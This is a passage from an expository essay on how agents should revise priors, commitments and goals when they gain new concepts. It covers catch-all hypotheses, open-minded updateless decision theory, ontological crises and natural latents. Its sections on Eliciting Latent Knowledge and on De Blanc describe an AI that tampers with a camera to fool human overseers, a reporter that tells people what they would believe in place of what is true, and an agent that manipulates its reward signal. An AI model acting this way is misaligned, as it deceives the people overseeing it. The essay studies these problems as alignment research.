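Schipper describes how slight doubts about a prior can lead to a large change in belief when an agent gains a new concept. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that a proposition and its negation should be equally probable, and 10% confident that the proposition should be twice as probable as its negation. It acts on whichever prior it trusts most. A new concept then splits its possibilities into finer cells, and each prior can be extended to those cells in many ways. If the agent considers ten extensions of the even prior and divides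 its confidence equally among them, each gets 9%. If it considers only one extension of the other prior, that extension keeps the full 10%, so the agent switches to it. The ratio between the old propositions changes from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. This happens because the most trusted prior depends on how many extensions the agent lists, much as the probabilities given by the principle of indifference depend on the number of cells. An agent that instead averaged its priors, weighted by its confidence in each, would keep the same ratio between the old propositions.

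### Reserving probability for "something else"

An agent can prepare for new possibilities by keeping some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which says that every hypothesis it has thought of is false. In an urn example from Schipper, an agent gives red 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When it discovers green, it moves 1/16 from "a new colour" to green, which leaves 3/16 for "a new colour". The probabilities of red and blue stay the same.

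*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no addition to handle new concepts. Someone who receives a wrapped book may wonder whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. Since it could be neither, their possibilities must already include a third cell, "other". When they learn what short stories are, they split "other" into "stories" and "something else still". On this view, every expansion is a refinement, and awareness growth means drawing finer distinctions within a fixed space of possibilities.

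Many philosophers object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all hypothesis, such as "some other theory", because it has no content. De Canson answers that we often know something about it. If the friend who gave you the book loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the most probable option. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false has reason to expect that nobody has proposed the right theory. Other hypotheses can also be as poorly understood as the catch-all, since a person without training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory".

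These are good answers to the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable probability. But conditioning also requires the agent to know how probable its evidence would be if the catch-all were true, and this is a harder problem. "Neither a novel nor poems" implies little about how heavy the parcel should be. Romanovskiy therefore favours a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, who leave indefinite both the catch-all's prior probability and the probability of the evidence given the catch-all. The agent can then compare its explicit hypotheses with one another, but it cannot calculate how probable any of them is overall.

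Steele and Stefánsson doubt that agents always have a catch-all in mind. They argue that to understand "everything else", an agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which it lacks. De Canson accepts that a person might wrongly believe that every book must be a novel or poems, and would then have no catch-all cell to split. She regards this as a failure to recognize what is logically possible. Bayesians already have trouble with such failures, so she concludes that awareness growth adds no new problem. She may be right, but an agent whose ontology is too small still needs some way to recover from the mistake.

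A catch-all hypothesis also does not remove the influence of an agent's ontology. If "other" starts at 0.1, a new hypothesis can get at most 0.1 until evidence supports it, and agents that reserved different amounts will disagree about it. If an agent set the reserve by indifference, dividing probability equally among "other" and the genres it had thought of, "other" would get 1/3 with two genres and 1/11 with ten.

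### Predicting unknown species

Statisticians have rules for how much probability to reserve for unseen kinds when an agent samples repeatedly from the same source. A naturalist on an unexplored island cannot assign probabilities to species she has never heard of, but she can estimate the probability that the next bird will belong to a new species. The oldest rule comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. After T observations, the next one has probability 1/(T + 1) of being a new species and n/(T + 1) of being a given species already seen n times.

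*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2022) describes De Morgan's rule with an imaginary urn that starts with one black ball. Whenever a naturalist draws the black ball, she returns it with a ball of a new colour, which represents a new species. Whenever she draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour. An agent that follows the rule expects about five species among the first 100 birds and between seven and eight among the first 1,000.

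A more general rule, due to Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, has two adjustable parameters. If the naturalist has seen k species in T observations,

probability of a new species = (αk + θ)/(T + θ),

probability of a species seen n times = (n − α)/(T + θ).

A higher θ makes new species more probable early on. A higher α, which must be below 1, makes each species already discovered add more to the probability of finding another. De Morgan's rule has α = 0 and θ = 1. Suppose the naturalist has seen six finches of one species, three gulls of another and one heron.

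| | New species | Finch | Gull | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan's rule | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| α = 1/2, θ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Zabell derived the general rule from a few assumptions. The main one, partition exchangeability, is that the names of the species and the order of the sightings don't affect the probability. For example, "the first two birds match and the third differs" is as probable as "the last two match and the first differs". The naturalist must also regard every pattern of matches as possible. The probability of seeing a known species next may depend only on T and how often she has seen that species, and the probability of seeing a new one may depend only on k and T.

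Schipper shows that these rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism. Discovering a fourth species lowers the probabilities of finches and gulls, but under De Morgan's rule finches stay twice as probable as gulls. Partition exchangeability alone does not guarantee reverse Bayesianism. A rule by the philosopher Theo Kuipers violates it, because the ratio between the probabilities of two known species changes with the number of species the agent knows. Schipper also shows how to work out the parameters from an agent's bets. Suppose an agent with α = 0 and no aversion to risk has seen one bird. If it would pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next bird is a new species, its θ must be 3. This method measures what the agent believes about novelty, but doesn't give the agent a reason to choose a θ of 3 over 1.

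These rules improve on Laplace's rule of succession in one respect, because the agent does not need a list of categories before it starts. It must still assume that it samples in a similar way each time, and it must be able to recognize when two birds belong to the same species. The rules also apply only to whether something new will turn up. Schipper notes that a discovery cannot shatter the agent's beliefs in these models, because the agent has no beliefs about what the new thing will be like. The rules would not help the man who had never thought of a surprise party, since it was the content of that idea that changed his mind.

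The agent also has to choose how finely to classify what it sees. After it has seen one bird, De Morgan's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next will be of the same species. If the agent sorts birds by family instead, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next will be of the same family. Birds of the same species belong to the same family, so an agent that accepted both answers would have to be certain that the second bird will not be a different species from the same family. It has no reason to believe this after seeing one bird, so it can apply the rule to species or to families, but not to both.

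## What happens to an agent's commitments when it revises its prior?

Suppose an agent commits to a plan that looks best under its prior, and then thinks of a possibility the prior left out. It can keep to the plan, or work out what it should have planned and do that instead.

### Acting on the prior after the evidence is in

A policy lists an action for every observation an agent might make. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, then follows that policy whatever it observes. Wei Dai first described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the agent does all its expected-value calculations before it receives any input, and afterwards only looks up the action its policy lists.

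*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) explains the appeal of updatelessness with a bet called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, you gain nothing by paying, so an agent that conditions on the coin refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450, compared with $0 for refusing, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

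An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Its policy might be to carry an umbrella when it sees clouds, for example. It can choose differently from an agent that conditions on its observations, but only when its action after one observation affects what would have happened after another. In those cases it still weighs possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. It pays the $100 after seeing heads if its prior probability for tails was above 1/11, because seeing heads does not change that prior. The agent's prior, and the ontology behind it, can therefore affect these choices permanently, whereas a forecaster's bad prior usually matters less as data accumulate.

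### Chicken against a predictor

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin study this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*, using the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. The other driver is a predictor that moves first, knowing how Alice would respond to either of its moves. Alice sees its move before she chooses.

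If Alice decides only after seeing the predictor's move, she swerves whenever it dares, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. So an updateless Alice who has thought of no other kind of predictor always dares.

But the predictor might be of a "crazy" type that dares regardless of Alice's policy, either by mistake or because it wants a crash. Macé and colleagues think a more realistic version would be a negotiator who has committed to an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered.

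Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If she always dares, normal predictors swerve and crazy ones crash into her, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1. Swerving is therefore better when p is above 1/10.

Alice's choice depends on p only because she is updateless. If she conditioned on seeing the predictor dare, she would swerve whatever the value of p, because swerving is then better against either type. If she sets p by indifference over the two types, p is 1/2, and she should swerve, because always daring is worth −5.

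Macé and colleagues call this use of indifference unrealistic, but it clearly shows how Alice's ontology affects her policy. Suppose she learns to distinguish two kinds of normal predictor, cautious and bold, which both swerve if they expect her to dare. Indifference over three types lowers p to 1/3, and swerving is still better. With nine kinds of normal predictor, p is 1/10 and the policies tie. With ten, p is 1/11 and always daring becomes the better policy, worth about −0.91. If Alice's payoff from a crash is −2.5 instead of −10, one split is enough to change her policy. She should then swerve when p is above 2/5, so she swerves with two types and dares with three.

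All the normal predictors behave alike in this game, so telling them apart gives Alice no information about the risk of a crash. Yet if she distinguishes ten kinds, she will drive straight at a predictor she has seen dare, even though only a crazy predictor would dare against her policy.

Under reverse Bayesianism, Alice would keep p, her probability for the crazy type, at 1/2 when she splits the normal type into ten kinds, so she would still swerve. But her commitment would then depend on the order in which she learned her concepts. If she had known all ten normal kinds before she thought of the crazy one, she would have started with equal probabilities for all eleven types, making p 1/11, and she would dare.

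### Three ways to respond to a new concept

Now suppose that Alice starts the game without ever having thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. It dares, and her surprise makes her think of the crazy type. Macé and colleagues distinguish three things she might do:

- **Closed-minded.** She ignores the new possibility and keeps to her plan. This isn't always possible, for instance if she has just discovered a rule that forbids the move she planned.
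- **Ex-ante optimal open-minded.** She works out the prior she should have had at the start, given the concepts she has now, and switches to the policy that this prior favours. She considers only policies that fit what she has already done, and she still does not condition on the predictor's move.
- **Unexploitable open-minded.** She does the same, unless revising her policy would let another agent exploit her. In that case she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before she gained the concept.

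The table shows what Alice gets if her revised prior gives the crazy type a probability of 1/2.

| Version | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The ex-ante optimal Alice loses 1 to normal predictors because they foresee that if they dare, she will think of crazy predictors, change her mind and swerve. They therefore dare, but they would have swerved if they could have relied on her to ignore the new idea.

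In this game no policy is both optimal under the revised prior and safe from exploitation. When Alice sees the predictor dare, she cannot tell whether it is normal or crazy, so she must respond the same way to both. If her policy is to swerve, normal predictors profit by daring. If her policy is to dare, she crashes into every crazy predictor, which is too great a risk under the revised prior. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can give an agent a concept that changes its policy in the adversary's favour, if the change hurts the agent against that adversary but helps it on average over all the possibilities.

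### Is it worth being exploitable?

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. The unexploitable Alice accepts a loss of 10 against crazy predictors to save 1 against normal ones, which is a bad trade if the two are equally likely. They also point out that an Alice with the same prior who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have swerved, and normal predictors would have exploited her, so open-mindedness leaves Alice no worse off than full awareness would have.

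In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that open-minded agents restart the commitment races he had described in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). In a commitment race, agents have a reason to commit themselves before they have thought carefully, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. He argued that someone can make a threat that an open-minded agent had never imagined, and the agent then revises its prior to include such threats and gives in. The reply was that other agents gain only by telling an open-minded agent about possibilities it would have wanted to know about from the start.

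That reply is reasonable if the agent's rule for setting priors responds only to relevant possibilities, but it fails if the rule is indifference. Suppose Alice knows ten kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind, and so always dares. Someone who wants her to swerve, and has no idea which type she will face, tells her before the game that some crazy predictors dare by mistake and others enjoy crashing. She now counts twelve types, two of them crazy, so p rises from 1/11 to 1/6 and she changes her policy to swerving. Normal predictors then dare, and she loses 1 in every game against them. Everything she heard was true, but none of it was evidence about how common crazy predictors are. Someone who wanted her to dare could have described more kinds of normal predictor instead. She would approve of either change under her revised prior, so her approval does not protect her.

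Another commenter, Dagon, objected that the model leaves out how common crazy opponents actually are. If one predictor in 1,000 is crazy, an Alice who always dares loses an average of 0.01 per game, while one who sets p at 1/2 and swerves loses 1. If one in five is crazy, daring loses an average of 2 per game and swerving still loses 1. So the ex-ante optimal version is better on average only if the rule for setting priors puts p on the correct side of 1/10. Closed-mindedness has no advantage here, since it amounts to setting p at zero without evidence.

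Dagon also suggested that Alice could allow for errors in her model from the beginning. According to the reply, a catch-all hypothesis might prevent some bad commitments, but Alice must still decide what to do when a specific new hypothesis occurs to her.

*Open-minded updatelessness* takes the rule for setting the prior in each state of awareness as an input, and mentions indifference, simplicity, naturalness and reverse Bayesianism as candidates without choosing among them. Alice might also estimate p by considering how evolution shapes the drivers she could meet. This approach seems the most promising for her because the estimate need not depend on how many names she has for drivers, although she would need a prior over evolutionary processes. The post also says that an agent may discover better principles for setting priors, but that there may be none to discover. The usual arguments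 for conditioning are unlikely to supply the rule, because Pettigrew drew conflicting norms from them.

An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. According to Macé and colleagues, it would need at least one of three reasons: that revising its policy takes too much computation, that it might later come to hold beliefs or preferences it does not endorse now, or that other agents would treat it differently. As an example of the third, a fixed policy may be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. If Alice knew that others could change her prior by teaching her new distinctions, she would have the second reason.

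### Learning which prior to use

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that open-minded agents still face a trade-off. The more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to its situation, but the more chances others have to manipulate it. No single rule determines, for every prior, which information is safe to act on. A commenter replied that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm it, open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend stopping. If the agent knows of no such reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to expect harm. This defends open-mindedness as a standard for judging policies, but an agent that stays open-minded can still be harmed in ways it has not yet thought of.

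Abram Demski gives a different reason to revise priors in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. An agent needs a broad prior in order to learn, but a broad prior includes many bizarre worlds, and an updateless agent never stops caring about them. Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward agents for conditioning on evidence. Suppose an agent's prior gives Earth and Lizard World 1/2 each, and the lizards pay $1,000 to anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If a policy of paying is worth $450 on Earth, then weighting by the prior makes paying worth $225 and refusing worth $500. The agent will therefore refuse on Earth, even after decades of evidence that it isn't in Lizard World.

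One commenter replied that a good prior would give such worlds very little probability. That is true, but it assumes the agent already has a good prior. Demski proposes that agents should keep learning which prior to use, and revise it as they find out which beliefs they ought to endorse. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a critic objected that others could punish an agent for these revisions too, so the trade-off remains.

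Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite procedure, in which the agent's hypotheses bargain over its policy. The default is the policy π₀ that the agent would follow if it conditioned on its evidence. If U_h(π) is the expected value of policy π when hypothesis h is true, the agent chooses the π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses, of the gains

U_h(π) − U_h(π₀).

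The agent's results under each hypothesis must be at least as good as they would be under the default. This protects an agent on Earth from the lizards, because it cannot accept worse results on Earth in exchange for better ones in Lizard World.

The plain product of gains depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If it splits one hypothesis into two that agree about everything relevant, their shared gain counts twice. Demski therefore suggests weighting hypotheses by their probabilities. If the probabilities serve as exponents, a hypothesis with probability 0.4 and gain g contributes g^0.4, and two halves with probability 0.2 each together contribute g^0.2 × g^0.2 = g^0.4. But this works only if the halves' probabilities still add up to 0.4, and under indifference they generally would not.

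Adding a hypothesis can also block every agreement. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite goals, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product cannot rise above zero. Demski acknowledges this and notes that no policy improves on the default for every hypothesis when each has an exact opposite.

If Alice used this procedure with the two types of predictor as her hypotheses, her default would be to swerve when the predictor dares, which gives −1 against either type. Always daring would gain her 1 if the predictor is normal but lose her 9 if it is crazy, and the procedure rules out a policy that does worse than the default under either hypothesis. She therefore swerves, no matter how many kinds of normal predictor she distinguishes. But she would also swerve if she thought only one predictor in a million was crazy, and she would always have dared before she thought of crazy predictors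 at all.

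## Can beliefs and goals be translated from one ontology to another?

Goals depend on an ontology too, because someone has to state them in terms of particular concepts. If an agent replaces those concepts, its goals may no longer refer to anything in its model of the world.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can judge any state of its model by looking at the atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function gives no value for the new model's states, because it was defined only on the states of the old model.

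To recover, the agent has to find what in the new model corresponds to the concepts of the old one. Researchers call this the ontology identification problem. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, compares it to a Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and has to find a new basis for that goal. He also points out that a goal can turn out to have no counterpart in the new model. If someone tells an agent to find his sister, the agent may learn that the person has no sister.

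An agent also has to translate its beliefs. For example, the rules that keep the ratios between old probabilities apply only once the agent knows which new propositions match the old ones.

An agent could avoid the crisis by having goals only about its own inputs, like Hutter's AIXI, which maximizes a reward signal. The set of possible inputs stays the same even when the agent's theories change. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

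### Matching two models by how they behave

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left", the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. The model consists of a table Tˣ of transition probabilities for each motor symbol x and a table A of the probabilities of the sensor symbols in each state.

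The agent looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and a map ψ in the other direction. Both maps are stochastic, so they can send one state to several states in the other model with different probabilities. The agent can then value a new state at the average utility of the old states that φ sends it to, weighted by their probabilities.

Good maps allow each model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of "left" in the new model, the agent could translate its state into the old model, apply "left" there and translate the result back. This amounts to multiplying the tables to get ψT₀φ, which should be close to T₁ (0 marks the old model and 1 the new one). The translated models should also predict similar sensor symbols, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback divergence, adds up the divergences over all states, and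 chooses the two maps that minimize the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best maps he found translate the new places as follows.

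| New place | Old place |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The middle place in the new corridor is two steps from either end. Each of the two inner places in the old corridor was one step from one end and two from the other, so the middle place resembles both of them about equally. The agent's goal of standing at the right end translates perfectly, because only the new right end corresponds to the old right end. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new second place would have a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

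Translation preserves beliefs less well. De Blanc remarks that an agent can translate its beliefs into the other model and back and nearly recover what it started with. This is true of the ends of the corridor but not the middle. If an agent is certain it is in the middle and translates that belief into the old model and back, it ends up only 28% confident that it is there, with about 36% on each of the neighbouring places.

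The maps also provide another candidate for the agent's prior. If the agent gave each of the four old places a probability of 1/4, ψ translates this into about 0.25 for each end, 0.18 for the second and fourth places and 0.14 for the middle. An agent that had always known about the five places, and was indifferent among them, would give each 0.2, so the translated prior still depends on the old ontology.

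De Blanc wants the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, so that the names of the hidden states make no difference. But he assumes that the agent's sensor and motor symbols stay fixed. Without this assumption, a map that swapped left with right everywhere, in the symbols as well as the places, would have exactly the same score but send the agent to the wrong end of the corridor. Halpern and Koller's argument relied on the same kind of freedom to reinterpret symbols, since a rule that ignores what words mean cannot distinguish "red" from "colourful". De Blanc's agent can use its fixed symbols to work out what the hidden states mean. De Blanc leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors.

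Even with fixed symbols, the search can give more than one result. De Blanc's program improved random maps by small steps and stopped at several different local optima, where no small change helped. He reports the best result of 10 runs. In a corridor, a person can see which translation makes sense, but an agent with an unfamiliar ontology might settle on a poor one without knowing it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. He suggests that programmers could describe a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on, which would help only if the agent's later ontology belonged to that family.

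### Translating a learned model for people

The two models can belong to different agents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers how people could learn what a trained model represents about the world. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and says this is closely related to ontology identification.

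"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A component called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering in some way to forecast the video correctly, but people who watch the video will not see it.

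Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can supply reliable answers for training only in situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would give the same answers in all of those situations. A direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's model that correspond to the diamond's location and answers from them. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe and answers accordingly. The two disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

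Translation can be easy when the model's concepts are finer versions of human ones. For example, a person may think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The direct translator then only has to find the point that contains the diamond and check which of the three descriptions fits. Christiano and colleagues worry more about models whose concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, and which a person may not even recognize as concepts.

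Since the training data cannot separate the two reporters, the choice between them depends on a prior. A human simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts, whose length depends on the predictor's ontology. A preference for simplicity could therefore favor either one. Suppose a human simulator takes a million bits to describe. If the predictor uses familiar concepts, a direct translator might take only 10,000 bits, and the preference for simplicity would select it. If the predictor works with fields and particles, defining "diamond" and "vault" in its terms might take two million bits, and the same preference would select the simulator.

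Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, because finding a concept spread across a very large model may take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues also consider favouring reporters that rely on early steps of the predictor's computation, since the predictor would normally compute where the diamond is before it computes what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a competent robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber takes it. A reporter that relies on the earliest possible steps may therefore report that belief as fact.

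*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is more optimistic about training that checks a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations, which might make honest answers the easiest to compute. None of these penalties is a translation rule that works whatever ontology the predictor has.

### Translating features

Lang and Forré (2025) precisely define translation between ontologies in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They want to learn what people value from their feedback, even when people misjudge what an AI system has done. In an early experiment, for example, evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Designers who knew the evaluators' beliefs could conclude that the evaluators valued grasping.

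In this framework, an ontology is a function λ that gives every possible course of events a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The value of a course of events is the sum of these strengths, weighted by how much the person likes each feature. A second function, ε, gives the strengths that the person believes are present after an observation.

If designers know both functions, a little feedback can reveal the weights. Lang and Forré imagine a child who rates four stories.

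| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of weights fits: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The designers can now predict how much the child will like any other story. But designers cannot use feedback to find the weight of a feature that the person never notices. If people rate code and miss every security flaw, their ratings fit any weight for security flaws, including a positive one.

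Designers usually do not know which features a person uses. They may have a richer ontology, λ̂, with its own belief function, ε̂. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the richer list of strengths into the person's list for every course of events, so that Ψλ̂ = λ. Lang and Forré call it belief-compatible if it also converts the beliefs, so that Ψε̂ = ε. They prove that if such a matrix exists, the richer model can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the person's own model can. If the feedback also leaves only one possible set of values in the richer model, the designers can learn those values without identifying the person's features or finding Ψ.

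Linearity restricts which ontologies can match. Suppose the designers' model has one feature for ghosts and another for chases. If a child finds each ghost as scary as two chases, a matrix can compute scariness from the strengths of these features. It can't if the child is scared only by ghosts that chase someone, so the designers' model would then need another feature for that combination.

A richer ontology can also make the feedback ambiguous. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button in a grid of four squares, which allows 16 arrangements. People do not care which way round the grid is, so for them there are only three: the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally opposite. They also see the grid only from below. If the designers' model allows mirror-image arrangements to have different values, people's feedback cannot rule out that pressing the button is worth 1 in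 one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image. The ambiguity disappears if the designers require mirror images to have the same value.

The designers need a further assumption, in this case a symmetry, just as an agent needs one to divide the probability of a coarse category among finer ones. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large pretrained models could supply the richer ontology, partly because other researchers have found linear maps from such features to ones people can interpret. They offer this as a proposal for future experiments.

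### Concepts that other models must contain

De Blanc's method and Lang and Forré's definition both start from two given ontologies. John Wentworth and David Lorell instead look for concepts that an agent could be sure of finding in another agent's ontology without knowing what that ontology is. They note in *Natural Latents* that people do manage to share concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down what a word might refer to. (Researchers have also measured similarities between the concepts of separately trained neural networks.)

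Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent explains the observations with an unobserved, or latent, variable. The theorem uses two properties that a latent may have:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the agent knows the latent, so the latent explains everything that they have in common. The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other.
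- **Redundancy.** Either observation on its own is enough to work out the latent. For example, one can tell the colour of a bicycle from any of several small patches of a photograph of it.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it has both properties. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, the temperature of the gas is approximately natural. Measuring either chunk gives almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the movements of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

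The proof depends on the fact that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Bob's latent M is a mediator and R is redundant, so R can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given M, the two observations are independent, so the results of the two calculations are independent too. But the results are always equal, and independent results can only always be equal if they never vary. So once Bob knows M, R has only one possible value.

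Bob's latent is a mediator if it explains everything the two observations have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any such mediator determines it. Bob can then translate her concept into his own terms, whatever the structure of his model. If his latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, so the agents have the same concept under different names.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latents that mediate, only natural ones are guaranteed to translate. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since conditioning on X₁ trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent is a function of that choice only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone. Bob could equally choose X₂, so Alice's latent must also be something that can be worked out from X₂ alone, and these two conditions together are exactly redundancy.

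The guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether most flips in the first batch were heads. The bias is a perfect mediator between the batches. The majority result is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. With a uniform prior over the bias, someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

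Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. An agent can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from a thousand flips, and a uniform prior assigns a probability of about 0.06 to biases within 0.03 of 1/2, where the majority is a matter of chance. The uncertainty therefore depends on the prior. With a uniform prior between 0.49 and 0.51, it would be about 0.99 bits, and the majority would hardly be redundant.

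### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either of two observations, with the same result, and the observations are independent given that quantity. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from June 2026, relates this condition to two older measures of what two variables have in common. Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much information two people, each seeing only one of the observations, could extract and be certain to agree on. Aaron Wyner measured the least information a latent needs to explain the whole relationship between the observations. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal.

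Suppose Alice sees the result of a fair coin toss, and Bob sees a copy that is sometimes wrong.

| Chance that the copy is wrong | Bits both can extract with certainty | Bits one observation gives about the other | Bits needed to explain the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

Any chance of error, however small, reduces the second column to zero. If Alice can see heads whether Bob sees heads or tails, then a quantity they must always agree on has the same value for both of Bob's observations. By the same reasoning, it has the same value for both of Alice's, so it never varies and carries no information.

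In a noisy world, then, useful natural latents are nearly always approximate. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, by the same author, appeared in July 2026 and works out how good the approximation can be. It defines a remainder for each agent, which is how much the other agent's observation would still reveal about the latent. For any latent and any pair of observations, the two remainders add up to

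(information in the latent about the observations − information the observations share) + agreement the latent leaves unexplained.

For the copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the simplest latent that explains everything contains 0.873 bits, and the observations share 0.531 bits. The remainders add up to the difference, 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits for each agent.

The post's more surprising result is that a remainder can persist however similar the observations become. If both observations are normally distributed measurements, and the latent has to explain all their agreement, each agent's remainder approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. It falls to zero only if the observations are identical. Letting the latent leave a little agreement unexplained reduces the remainder, and the best balance leaves about a fifth of a bit of each kind of error.

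The bias of a die shows the same effect. If Alice and Bob have each seen an equally long run of rolls, Bob's run would double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate. This is worth half a bit regardless of how many rolls she has already seen. The post concludes that an AI system's version of any concept it shares with people will differ somewhat from theirs. The difference matters less as data accumulates, because half a bit measures relative precision. After 1,000 flips of a roughly fair coin, Alice knows its bias to within about 0.016, and Bob's flips would narrow this to 0.011. After a million flips each, the remainder is still half a bit, but both agents know the bias so precisely that the remainder would rarely affect a decision.

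Wentworth and Lorell's earlier version of the theory allowed latents to contain randomness of their own, which led to much less satisfying guarantees, according to their announcement of *Natural Latents*. In July 2026, it was still an open question whether latents without such randomness can always do about as well, and there was a $500 prize for an answer. The July post reports a solution only for normally distributed observations.

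### What natural latents imply for priors

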